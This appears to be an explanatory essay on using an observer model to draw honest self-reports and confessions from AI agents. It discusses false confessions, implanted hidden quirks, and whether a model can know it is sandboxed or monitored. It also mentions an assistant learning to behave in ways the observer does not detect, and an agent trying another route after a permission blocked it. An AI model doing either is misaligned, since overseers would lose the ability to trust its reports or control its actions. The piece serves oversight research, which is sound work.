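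A model that readily confesses may confess to things it hasn't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits they had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four of these traits in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so for 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since models can invent citations without special training. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) provides a clearer case. It tried to draw confessions from models with implanted quirks, but a control model without one also produced a specific confession, about goals such as maximizing engagement and collecting data. The details of the confession depended largely on the question.

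Researchers should therefore include questions about misconduct that certainly didn't happen, just as survey researchers asked people whether they had received a donated organ. For example, a coding agent that had no network connection while it worked should not confess to uploading files.

### Facts outside the model

Training can improve a model's reports about its past actions or likely responses. It cannot teach the model whether its sandbox is sealed or its logs are read, because those facts may leave no trace in anything the model processes. Suppose two overnight sessions are identical word for word, but a person reads the log of only one the next morning. A model trained to score how likely its log is to be read would receive the same input in both sessions and have to give both the same score. Over many such pairs, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, the same as chance, however long it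 had trained.

Training could still discourage false certainty. Suppose 60% of sessions run in a sandbox and nothing in the conversation shows which ones. If the observer states a probability $p$ that there is a sandbox, its average reward under the earlier formula is

$$1 - 0.6\,(1 - p)^2 - 0.4\,p^2$$

Always saying there is certainly a sandbox would earn an average of 0.60, while always answering "60%" would earn 0.76, the highest possible average, so the observer would learn to answer "60%" every time. That answer is more honest than a confident "yes", but it wouldn't help a programmer tell which sessions had a sandbox, and it would be wrong at a company that used one for every session.

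None of the observer's five tests covered a sandbox, a network connection or monitoring. The closest test covered false claims of running code, which concern the assistant's own actions. An observer might be useful when the agent has come across evidence about its surroundings, for example by reading its network settings. Researchers could then ask the observer what the settings were and whether the agent took them into account, and check its answers against the session's records.

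The researchers warn against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to behave in ways the observer doesn't detect. They also haven't tested the observer on models with hidden objectives or checked the accuracy of its free-form answers. If the observer proves reliable, the programmer could ask it in the morning whether the agent had tried another route after a permission blocked it. The programmer would still need the network logs to find out whether any files left the machine.
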